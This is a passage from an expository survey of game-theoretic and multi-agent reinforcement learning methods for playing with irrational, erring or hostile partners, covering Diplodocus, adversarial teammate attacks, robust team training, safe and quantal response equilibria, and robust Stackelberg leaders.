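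| Program | Assumption about the other players | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Mixture of human-like players | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Mixture with a wider range of $\lambda$ | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | They play exactly like a clone of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | They play its own equilibrium | 13% | 32 |

The tournament shows that both versions of Diplodocus played at an expert level, and that DORA's equilibrium was a poor guide to playing with people. The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. In a separate test among programs, where the differences were clearer, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%.

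BRBot approximates a best response to a clone, a model trained to imitate human play, much like the agent that Carroll and colleagues trained for the cooking game Overcooked. The clone blunders more than the people it imitates, so an agent that best-responds to it learns to rely on those blunders and misjudges positions where a real opponent would play accurately. Bakhtin and colleagues avoid this by modelling humans as players who also plan a little.

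### A teammate under hostile control

An attacker who takes over one member of a trained team can do harm just by refusing to help. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attacker that also causes its teammates to act badly. Like the adversarial policies used against game-playing programs, it faces victims whose policies are fixed, but it faces several of them. It trains in simulation with access to the full state of the game, and afterwards acts using only its own observations.

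The attacker needs some measure of its influence on each victim. An obvious choice is mutual information, which measures how much the attacker's action $a$ reveals about the victim's next action $b$:

$$I(a;b)=H(b\mid s)-H(b\mid s,a).$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, including what the victims are doing, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An attacker can raise this number without influencing anyone by choosing actions that fit what the victim was going to do anyway, which makes the second term small. Li and colleagues therefore keep only the first term. In one simulated task, an attacker that kept both did worse than an ordinary adversarial policy.

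Making victims unpredictable isn't enough to make a team fail, because some unusual actions are harmless. Li and colleagues therefore train a second learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", to choose a target action $g_i$ for each victim that will hurt the team in the long run. The attacker's reward becomes

$$r+w\sum_i d(\hat p_i,g_i),$$

where $r$ rewards damage to the team, $\hat p_i$ is a prediction of victim $i$'s next action, $d$ measures how closely the prediction matches the target, and $w$ is a weight. The oracle learns to set firm targets for victims that are easy to influence and vaguer ones for the rest.

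This attack did more damage than the earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, which consisted of six StarCraft battles and six tasks involving robot joints. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker drew some of its teammates away from the direct route, so the team reached the enemy in two groups. The first group died before the second could help. The survivors then fired at different targets instead of destroying enemies one at a time.

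Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the others gathered as usual, but under the new one, a second robot left the group to join it. Over ten trials per method, the new attack did significantly better than each of the others. The physical effect was modest, since the hostile robot misled only one other, but that could be enough to defeat a team that needs all its members.

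### When the attacker's aim is unknown

A team could prepare for such an attacker by training against the worst one it can find, but a compromised teammate might have a different goal or only be broken. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) gives each agent a hidden type between 0 and 1. An agent of type 0 tries to make the team succeed, an agent of type 1 tries to make it fail, and agents with types in between have other aims. The other agents don't know which agent, if any, is compromised or what its aim is.

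They look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every policy is optimal after every history, given the player's beliefs at that point, and players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule doesn't apply after a move that no type would make, so the definition doesn't specify what Bob should believe when Ann unexpectedly continues.

If the team plays $\pi$ and the compromised agent plays $\rho$, let $V(\pi,\rho)$ be the team's expected reward. Kazari and Dán judge the team by its average regret,

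$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\rho)-V(\pi,\rho)\Big],$$

which is what it loses by not knowing the attacker in advance.

There are infinitely many possible aims, so they sort attackers by the damage they do to an ordinary trained team, $\pi_0$. If that team earns $V_{\max}$ with no attacker and $V_{\min}$ with the worst one, an attacker's severity is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\pi_0,\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

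They divide attack severity into $K$ equal bands and train the team against the worst attacker in each band. Meanwhile, a separate network learns to estimate from past observations which agent is compromised and how severe the attack is.

The bands limit how much a team can lose by being too cautious. Suppose a team knows that the attacker is in band $k$ and plays the policy with the best worst case against that band. The ordinary team would earn at least $V_{\max}-\frac{k}{K}(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$ there, so the cautious team is guaranteed at least as much. No team can earn more than $V_{\max}$, so the regret is at most

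$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min}).$$

If $V_{\max}$ is 100, $V_{\min}$ is 20 and there are four bands, the regret against the mildest attackers is at most 20. With a single band, the bound is 80. In practice the team has to estimate the band, and the bound doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

Kazari and Dán tested the method with four bands in four environments. The table gives win rates in a StarCraft battle with five agents, against three attackers, and includes the two-timescale training of Liu and colleagues. The last column is for a team trained against the attacker it faced. The other teams had not trained with any of the three attackers.

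| Attacker | Ordinary team | Two-timescale training | Kazari and Dán's team | Team that knew the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimises the team's reward | 0% | 22% | 72% | 75% |
| Also tries to look normal | 10% | 12% | 52% | 83% |
| Tries harder to look normal | 38% | 57% | 71% | 90% |

The new team does almost as well as possible against the openly hostile attacker, but falls well short of that against those that hide. Against the mildest attackers from its own training, it won 66% of battles, while a team trained with the two-timescale method won 84%. Any test against a particular set of attackers can also miss a stronger one, as happened repeatedly with KataGo.

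Without the estimate of the attacker, the team's win rate against the openly hostile attacker fell from 72% to 33%. Surprisingly, a team that was given the true severity band in both training and play won only 34%. Two attackers in the same band can behave differently, so a team that relies on the band may be unprepared for an attacker it hasn't met.

### Adversaries that must be rational

Adversarial training searches for the partners an agent handles worst, so it could also help agents work with unfamiliar but friendly partners. In a cooperative game, though, the search usually finds a partner that sabotages the game. The following game is modelled on an example in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Each player earns the number shown.

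| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversarial column player always plays E to make the row player do badly. Both then earn −1 whatever the row player does, so the row player learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against its own reward in the game.

They prevent it by adding a constraint. Each agent may pursue its adversarial objective $O_i$ only with a policy that is a best response to something its partner could play:

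$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})\ \text{for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

This rules out E, which is never a best response, just as Bob's rationality ruled out r. If the row player plays A, the adversary can still play D, which would be sensible with a partner who played B. The row player can learn from that and ends up mixing A and B equally, which earns ½ with any rational partner.

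The constraint uses only the first level of common rationality. It requires a partner's policy to be a best response to some belief, which may be wrong. This prepares an agent for partners with other conventions, but not for partners who take actions like E by mistake. The constraint also allows some hostile policies. In Chicken, the adversary can still go straight every time, because that is a best response to a driver who swerves. In a two-player zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing, since doing the most damage is a best response.

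Rational Policy Gradient, the method that enforces the constraint, gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary, with parameters $\theta$, only tries to earn as much as it can with its manipulator, whose parameters are $\theta^M$. The manipulator tries to shape what the adversary learns:

$$\theta'=\theta+\nabla_{\theta}\,U(\theta,\theta^M),\qquad \theta^M\leftarrow\theta^M+\nabla_{\theta^M}\,O(\theta').$$

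The second step takes the first into account, so the manipulator changes its play according to how the adversary will respond. In the table, it would play B to teach the adversary to play D. Like the optimisers in repeated games, the manipulator steers a learner, but here the result is a more useful training opponent. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

Lauffer and colleagues first used the method to train pairs of agents that do well with copies of themselves but badly with each other. This is a common way to produce partners with different conventions, and CoMeDi, the method behind *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, is a version of it. These are the rewards in the smallest *Overcooked* kitchen:

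| Method | With a copy of itself | With the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity, unconstrained | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop each other from serving soup, which made it look as if the methods had found incompatible conventions. The kitchen has hardly any conventions to find, so a low score when agents are paired isn't enough to show that they have learned different ones.

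The method can also expose a weakness without sabotage. In the same kitchen, a self-play agent that earned 240 with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent's policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise. Each waited for the other to move, much as people and agents had blocked each other in the 2019 study.

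In a coin-collecting game where partners do well if they pick the same colour, an unconstrained adversary reduced every victim's reward to 0 by collecting nothing. Two constrained attacks were more informative. The first searched for partners with whom another agent did well but the victim did badly. It cut a self-play agent's reward from 0.98 to 0.16, while two agents trained against constrained adversaries still earned 0.72 and 0.84. The second simply minimised the victim's reward and missed the self-play agent's weakness, leaving its reward at 0.96.

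Agents trained with the diversity method also worked better with partners from other training runs. In a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, they did almost perfectly in one of the two roles with every partner tried, while self-play agents trained with different settings could not work together at all. All these partners were programs, which were more consistent than the people in the earlier studies.

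The method roughly triples the training time of the diversity algorithm, and its gradient estimates are so noisy that training requires large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training converges to policies that satisfy the constraint.

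## Solution concepts that allow for irrational players

Rational Policy Gradient keeps irrational partners out of training, whereas several solution concepts include irrational behaviour in the definition of a solution. Each has a parameter for how much irrationality to expect, such as the probability that an opponent is hostile or the number of players who may do anything at all. Users have to choose its value, often with little evidence.

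### Safe equilibrium

In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, player 2 is hostile with probability $\varepsilon$ and rational otherwise, so its overall strategy is

$$\sigma_2=\varepsilon\,\tau_2+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho_2 ,$$

where $\tau_2$ does player 1 the most harm and $\rho_2$ is a best response to player 1. Player 1 best-responds to the whole mixture. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, and with $\varepsilon=1$ player 1 plays a security strategy.

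In Chicken, a hostile driver always goes straight. Player 1 is indifferent between its two actions if the other driver swerves nine times in ten overall. If the rational driver swerves with probability $r$, this requires

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r=0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{0.9}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the rational driver swerves 94.7% of the time, which offsets the hostile driver, so player 1 can keep swerving 90% of the time. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rational driver always swerves ($r=1$). Above that, the other driver goes straight too often even if the rational one always swerves, so player 1 should always swerve. A rational opponent who knows this always goes straight, and player 1's expected reward drops from −0.1 to −1.

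Below the threshold, always swerving and always going straight are also safe equilibrium strategies, because each is part of a pure Nash equilibrium. Above the threshold, the only safe equilibrium strategy is to always swerve.

In Ganzfried's game with three targets, the defender's strategy changes at two thresholds:

| Probability that the attacker is hostile | Chance of guarding targets 1, 2 and 3 | Defender's worst case |
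|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.314 | 31.4%, 46.6%, 22.0% (Nash) | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44.4%, 36.7%, 19.0% | −1.77 |
| 0.569 to 1 | 61.4%, 1.3%, 37.3% (security) | −0.96 |

The thresholds come from how often the Nash attacker already chooses certain targets, just as the threshold in Chicken comes from the equilibrium opponent going straight one time in ten. The Nash attacker picks target 1 with probability 0.314, and target 1 or 3 with probability 0.569. As long as the share of hostile attackers is no higher than the corresponding probability, rational attackers can adjust so that the overall mixture of attacks stays the same.

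Because the mixture never changes, the defender expects −0.96 in every row. This is no more than its security strategy guarantees, so it gains nothing by estimating $\varepsilon$. The driver in Chicken has more reason to estimate $\varepsilon$, since the security strategy in that game guarantees only −1.

A safe equilibrium always exists. Ganzfried's proof splits each player into a hostile half and a rational half and applies Nash's existence theorem to the resulting four-player game. Computing a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast algorithm is known. This can be shown by giving every player an extra action that leaves everyone with a lower payoff than any outcome of the original game. Hostile players always choose this action, which lowers the payoffs of all a rational player's options equally. Rational players never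 choose it, so the rational halves must be playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Small games can still be solved. Ganzfried's exact method took under four seconds on average for two players with 25 actions each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each. An approximate method handled three players with 25 actions each in under two seconds, but players could still gain roughly 0.06 to 0.08 by switching strategies, in games with rewards between 0 and 1.

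With several opponents, the definition assumes that each hostile player acts alone. In the odd-one-out game, three players who each toss a coin are therefore in a safe equilibrium at every $\varepsilon$. Each has an expected payoff of 0, because one hostile player cannot lower a coin-tosser's expected payoff while the remaining player also tosses a coin. But two players who agreed on a number could still hold the third to −1.

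### Restricted Nash response

Assuming hostility is pessimistic, and a player who has watched an opponent may have a better guess. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) starts from a model of the opponent that is probably broadly right but may be out of date. It assumes that the opponent in a two-player zero-sum game follows the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to best-respond. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At $p=0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

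Suppose the model always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. If $p$ is below 1/3, the free part of the opponent can add enough paper and scissors to make its overall play uniform, and the response is uniform too. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the response plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time, which is the compromise described earlier. Above 2/3, the response always plays paper.

No equally safe strategy earns more from the modelled opponent. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the exploitability of the response $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ for the model and $v$ for the value of the game. The free part of the opponent does as much damage as it can, so player 1 earns

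$$p\,u(\sigma_1,\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

Another strategy $\sigma_1'$ that is no more exploitable than $\sigma_1$ would earn at least $p\,u(\sigma_1',\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon)$. Since $\sigma_1$ is a best response in the modified game, $u(\sigma_1,\sigma_{\text{fix}})$ must be at least $u(\sigma_1',\sigma_{\text{fix}})$. The argument requires a zero-sum game, where an opponent that maximizes its own reward also minimizes the player's.

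Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They set $p$ so that each response was exploitable for about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The table gives winnings against the modeled program and average winnings against seven other programs, which show what happens when the model is wrong.

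| Program in the model | Strategy | Against that program | Against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60 | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| A60 | Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti4 | Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |

A60 was a failed experiment with large weaknesses. Against it, a restricted Nash response is a better choice than the near-equilibrium strategy if the model of the opponent has more than about an 8% chance of being right. PsOpti4 was a respectable player, so there is less to gain by exploiting it, and the chance has to be above about 31%.

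Computing a response took less than a day on one processor because it requires solving just one modified game. That game was a simplified version of hold'em with about 6 billion states instead of nearly $10^{18}$, so the limit of 100 millibets applies to the simplified version. Building a model typically required 5 million observed hands, although 1 million could be enough.

Johanson and colleagues also built a player that chose among four such responses as it played. It won more than the near-equilibrium strategy against two unfamiliar programs, while a similar player that chose among best responses did poorly.

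### Counting irrational players

A designer may have neither a model of the opponents nor a probability that they are hostile. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an alternative that Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced in 2006, which only limits how many players may misbehave. It combines two requirements:

- **$k$-resilience:** no coalition of up to $k$ players can gain by changing their strategies together;
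- **$t$-immunity:** if up to $t$ players do anything at all, nobody else is worse off.

For a set of strategies $\sigma$, immunity means that

$$U_i(\tau_T,\sigma_{-T})\;\ge\;U_i(\sigma)$$

for every group $T$ of at most $t$ players, every strategy $\tau_T$ they might use and every player $i$ outside the group, as *Gamu Blue* (2024) sets out. A $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium is $t$-immune, and it stays $k$-resilient whatever those $t$ players do. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) adds approximate versions that tolerate small gains and losses. A Nash equilibrium is the $(1,0)$ case.

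*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) describes the $t$ players as having unknown utilities and compares them to faulty players or adversaries. The designer therefore doesn't need to know whether one of them is confused, faulty or pursuing an unexpected goal.

The odd-one-out game has a $(1,1)$-robust equilibrium in which everyone picks 0. If one player switches to 1, that player pays the other two, and neither of them has a reason to follow. The equilibrium is neither 2-resilient nor 2-immune, because two players who switched together would each gain 1 at the third's expense. The coin toss is also immune to one deviator, but it isn't $(1,1)$-robust, because a player who knew that one opponent always picked 0 would do better to pick 0 as well.

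In a two-player game, $(1,1)$-robustness requires each player to have a dominant strategy, so rock-paper-scissors has no $(1,1)$-robust equilibrium. For example, uniform play is not a best response to an opponent who always plays rock.

Apart from the Nash case, these equilibria need not exist. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) shows that finding them is undecidable in general for games in which many players repeatedly act at the same time, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The paper also gives two reasons designers might still want such an equilibrium. One person may control both a laptop and a phone on a network, so the two devices can easily form a coalition, and Nash strategies may punish a deviator in ways that hurt bystanders.

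### Quantal response

Most people's mistakes are neither hostile nor arbitrary. Quantal response, the error model behind the simulated intruders, makes better actions more likely but not certain. In the usual logit form, player $i$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,\pi_{-i})}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u_i(a',\pi_{-i})}},$$

where $u_i(a,\pi_{-i})$ is the expected reward of $a$ and $\lambda$ again measures rationality. At $\lambda=0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response.

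A driver in Chicken who expects the other to swerve 95% of the time earns 0.45 on average by going straight and −0.05 by swerving. With $\lambda=1$, the driver goes straight with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. With $\lambda=10$, this rises to 99.3%. Mistakes that lower the payoff more are much rarer. If the other driver is certain to go straight, a driver with $\lambda=1$ also goes straight only about once in 8,000 games.

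In a quantal response equilibrium, every player errs in this way and correctly expects the others' errors. With $\lambda=1$, Chicken has one such equilibrium in which each driver swerves 77.6% of the time, so they crash in 5% of games instead of 1%. As with Diplodocus, the players must share the same model of errors. The concept predicts behaviour but does not guarantee any player a minimum reward.

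Modelling players' errors doesn't always determine which equilibrium they reach. With $\lambda=1$, Chicken has a symmetric equilibrium and two asymmetric ones, in which one driver swerves 99.8% of the time and the other 27%. With $\lambda=0.4$, only the symmetric equilibrium remains. But multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten, so no positive $\lambda$ is low enough to guarantee a single equilibrium in every game.

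### Adding aversion to risk

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, remove this dependence on the game by making the players risk-averse as well. Each player imagines an adversary who can shift the others' strategies from $\pi_{-i}$ to some other distribution $q$, at a price that rises with the size of the shift. In one common version the player solves

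$$\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{q}\Big[u_i(\pi_i,q)+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{-i})\Big]+\frac1\lambda H(\pi_i).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $H$ is entropy, which rewards randomising and produces the logit errors. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, the penalty on shifts becomes so large that the player considers only average reward. As $\tau$ grows, the player prepares for the worst case. The players are in a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium if each player's strategy solves this problem given the others' strategies.

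Risk aversion can change which action has the higher value for the driver who expects the other to swerve 95% of the time. With $\tau=0.1$, the risk-adjusted value of going straight is 0.045, still above the −0.05 for swerving. With $\tau=0.5$, the driver weighs going straight as if the other went straight 93% of the time, so its value falls to −4.16, below the −0.06 for swerving.

The imagined adversaries also make the equilibrium easier to compute. The rewards appear only in the zero-sum contest between each player and its own adversary. The real opponents affect that contest only through the penalty the adversary incurs for shifting their strategies. Mazumdar and colleagues treat the adversaries as extra players, turning an $n$-player game into a $2n$-player game. If the real players are risk-averse and error-prone enough, no-regret learning in the larger game leads to a risk-averse quantal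 response equilibrium of the original. The required levels of risk aversion and error depend on the penalty and the error term, but not on the rewards. The result covers all finite one-shot games and all Markov games with a fixed number of steps.

Mazumdar and colleagues also find parameters within the tractable range that reproduce people's average play in 13 two-player games to within 1%. This shows the range is wide enough to include human-like play. It is weaker evidence that the concept can predict play in a new game, because the parameters vary from game to game.

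*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) applies the idea to Q-learning. Its method provably converges in every two-player Markov game with discounted rewards, whereas the convergence proof for Nash-Q requires every stage game to have a special form.

### Small errors in the rewards

Gonzales and colleagues use the same equilibrium where a learner can only estimate the Q-values. Their stability guarantee, which also limits the effect of small alterations to recorded rewards, compares the equilibrium policies for two sets of estimates, $Q$ and $\tilde Q$:

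$$\|\pi(Q)-\pi(\tilde Q)\|_1\;\le\;\frac{c}{\mu}\,\|Q-\tilde Q\|_\infty ,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mu$ depends on the players' risk aversion and rationality. Nash equilibrium has no such bound. In their example, two players earn 1 each if both choose their first action, $\alpha$ each if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Standard rules for selecting an equilibrium pick the first action when $\alpha$ is 0.999 and the second when it is 1.001.

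A rule that always picked the first action would avoid this jump, but no rule can avoid every jump. When a lone player's two actions are worth 0.01 and 0, the only equilibrium is to play the first, but an estimation error that swaps the values makes playing the second the only equilibrium. The same error would only lower the share of the time a logit player with $\lambda=10$ plays the first action from 52.5% to 47.5%.

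The bound cannot hold at every setting because it assumes a unique equilibrium. Without risk aversion, the drivers in Chicken have three equilibria at $\lambda=1$, and a learner could switch between them.

Gonzales and colleagues tested their algorithm in two games. In one, a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, the less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. The hare hunters kept more of their reward when a partner sometimes acted wrongly, but the stag hunters would have had to lose two thirds of theirs to earn as little as 20. (In their theory, agents with a small $\tau$ are nearly risk-neutral, but in discussing the experiments, Gonzales and colleagues call these agents the most risk-averse. The descriptions here follow that discussion.)

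*Overcooked* gives better evidence for risk aversion, because risk-averse agents lost little reward in self-play there. When the partner took a fixed, useless action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while agents trained with a Nash-based method or a risk-neutral quantal response method kept less than 40%. This suggests that risk aversion matters more in *Overcooked* than allowing for errors.

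Moderately risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as unfamiliar Nash-trained partners. Soup deliveries reward the whole team, so the difference presumably comes from individual rewards for steps such as fetching onions. It doesn't show that the pairs served more soup.

### Leaders whose followers make mistakes

Some players, such as an airport that schedules patrols or a government that sets taxes, must announce a policy before the others act. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) uses a small game to explain the value of committing first. The leader, who commits first, picks the row, and its reward is listed first.

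| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the leader plays a with probability $x$, the follower earns $x$ from c and $2(1-x)$ from d. The follower prefers d when $x$ is below 2/3, and the leader then earns $3+x$. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader's best commitment is $x=2/3$, which earns it 3.67. If the follower picks c instead, the leader earns only 1.67. Because the follower earns the same from both actions at $x=2/3$, even an infinitesimal error could lead it to pick c.

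The leader gains by pushing the follower to the point where it is about to switch actions, so the leader's best commitment tends to produce a tie between the follower's actions, as the network defenders' plans did.

Pita and colleagues plan for a follower who may choose any action within $\varepsilon$ of its best. Here the leader has to keep d ahead of c by $\varepsilon$, so

$$x=\frac{2-\varepsilon}{3}.$$

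With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the leader earns 3.57, which is 0.1 less than it would earn without the protection. With $\varepsilon$ above 2, the leader can no longer rule out c and uses its security strategy, which earns 2. In zero-sum games this protection changes nothing, because a follower's mistakes can only help the leader. Finding the best commitment against several possible types of follower is NP-hard with or without the margin.

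They tested their plans in a game modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, in which people chose one of eight doors to rob while pirates guarded three. Their method also allowed for anchoring, a tendency to assume that unfamiliar events are equally likely. In one version of the game, where participants saw the exact guarding probabilities, a plan with both allowances averaged −0.33 for the guards, compared with −2.19 for the standard plan, which assumes a rational thief. In another version, where small errors did the guards less harm, the standard plan did significantly better than all the others tested.

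A leader with several followers faces a further difficulty, because they also respond to each other and may reach any of several equilibria. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, choose the leader's policy $x_0$ by solving

$$\max_{x_0}\;\min_{x\in X_\varepsilon(x_0)}\;u_0(x_0,x).$$

The set $X_\varepsilon(x_0)$ contains the followers' approximate coarse correlated equilibria, in which no follower could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by always playing a single action instead. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for followers who stop optimising early and for followers whose rewards differ slightly from the leader's estimates. An error of at most $\gamma$ in the rewards changes the gain from switching by at most $2\gamma$.

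Finding the worst equilibrium in this set is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can come within a known factor of it in "smooth" games, where selfish play cannot make the group much worse off than the best joint plan. For one family of traffic-like games, that factor is 0.4. Their practical algorithm, which has no such guarantee, trains the followers to hurt the leader and adjusts the weight on the followers' own rewards to keep the reward they give up close to $\varepsilon$.

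In a game with three followers and seven actions per player, a leader trained against ordinary learners scored 104 against similar followers and −232 against followers that also aimed to hurt it. With a large $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues' leader scored 221 against the first group and −53 against the second. The results are noisy and include only the best 10 of the 20 policies trained with each method.

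They also designed taxes for a simulated economy and scored them on equality and productivity combined. The table compares taxpayers like those in training with more risk-averse ones.

| Tax policy | Taxpayers as in training | More risk-averse taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 162 |
| Saez formula, from tax theory | 381 | 189 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 386 | 123 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 375 | 164 |

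The robust policy lost much less than the ordinary learned policy when the taxpayers changed, but a formula with no learning did even better. These figures are inconsistent with Zhao and colleagues' description of their policy as within a standard error of the best for every type of taxpayer.

### When the setting is wrong

The concepts fail in different ways when the other players are more or less irrational than expected.

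| Concept | If the others are more irrational than expected | If they are less irrational than expected | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe equilibrium | Losses grow with the share of hostile players | Needless caution, which rational players may exploit | PPAD-hard |
| Restricted Nash response | Losses stay within the chosen exploitability | Not applicable; the risk is a wrong model | About as hard as solving the zero-sum game |
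| $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium | No guarantee beyond $k$ or $t$ players | No loss, if such an equilibrium exists | Undecidable in general |
| Quantal response equilibrium | No guarantee | Needless errors by the player itself | Hard in some games |
| Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium | Depends on how far play departs from the prediction | Players may give up cooperative gains | Tractable with enough risk aversion and error |
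| Leader's margin $\varepsilon$ | The leader can lose as much as with no margin | A small loss, until the margin forces a security strategy | NP-hard in general |

In Chicken, underestimating or overestimating $\varepsilon$ can greatly reduce a driver's payoff. Suppose a driver expects 5% of the others to be hostile and swerves nine times in ten. If 30% turn out to be hostile and the rest behave as predicted, the driver averages −0.57, while always swerving would have averaged −0.34. A driver who wrongly expects 20% to be hostile always swerves. Once rational drivers learn this, they always go straight, and the cautious driver gets −1 instead of the −0.1 it could have expected.

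How much a player can lose under quantal response depends on whether it uses the concept to predict others or to choose its own policy. In the symmetric equilibrium at $\lambda=1$, a driver who follows the equilibrium policy loses 3.02 on average against someone who always goes straight, compared with 1.9 for the Nash mixture. A driver who uses the same equilibrium only to predict the other driver expects them to swerve 77.6% of the time, so it always swerves and never loses more than 1.
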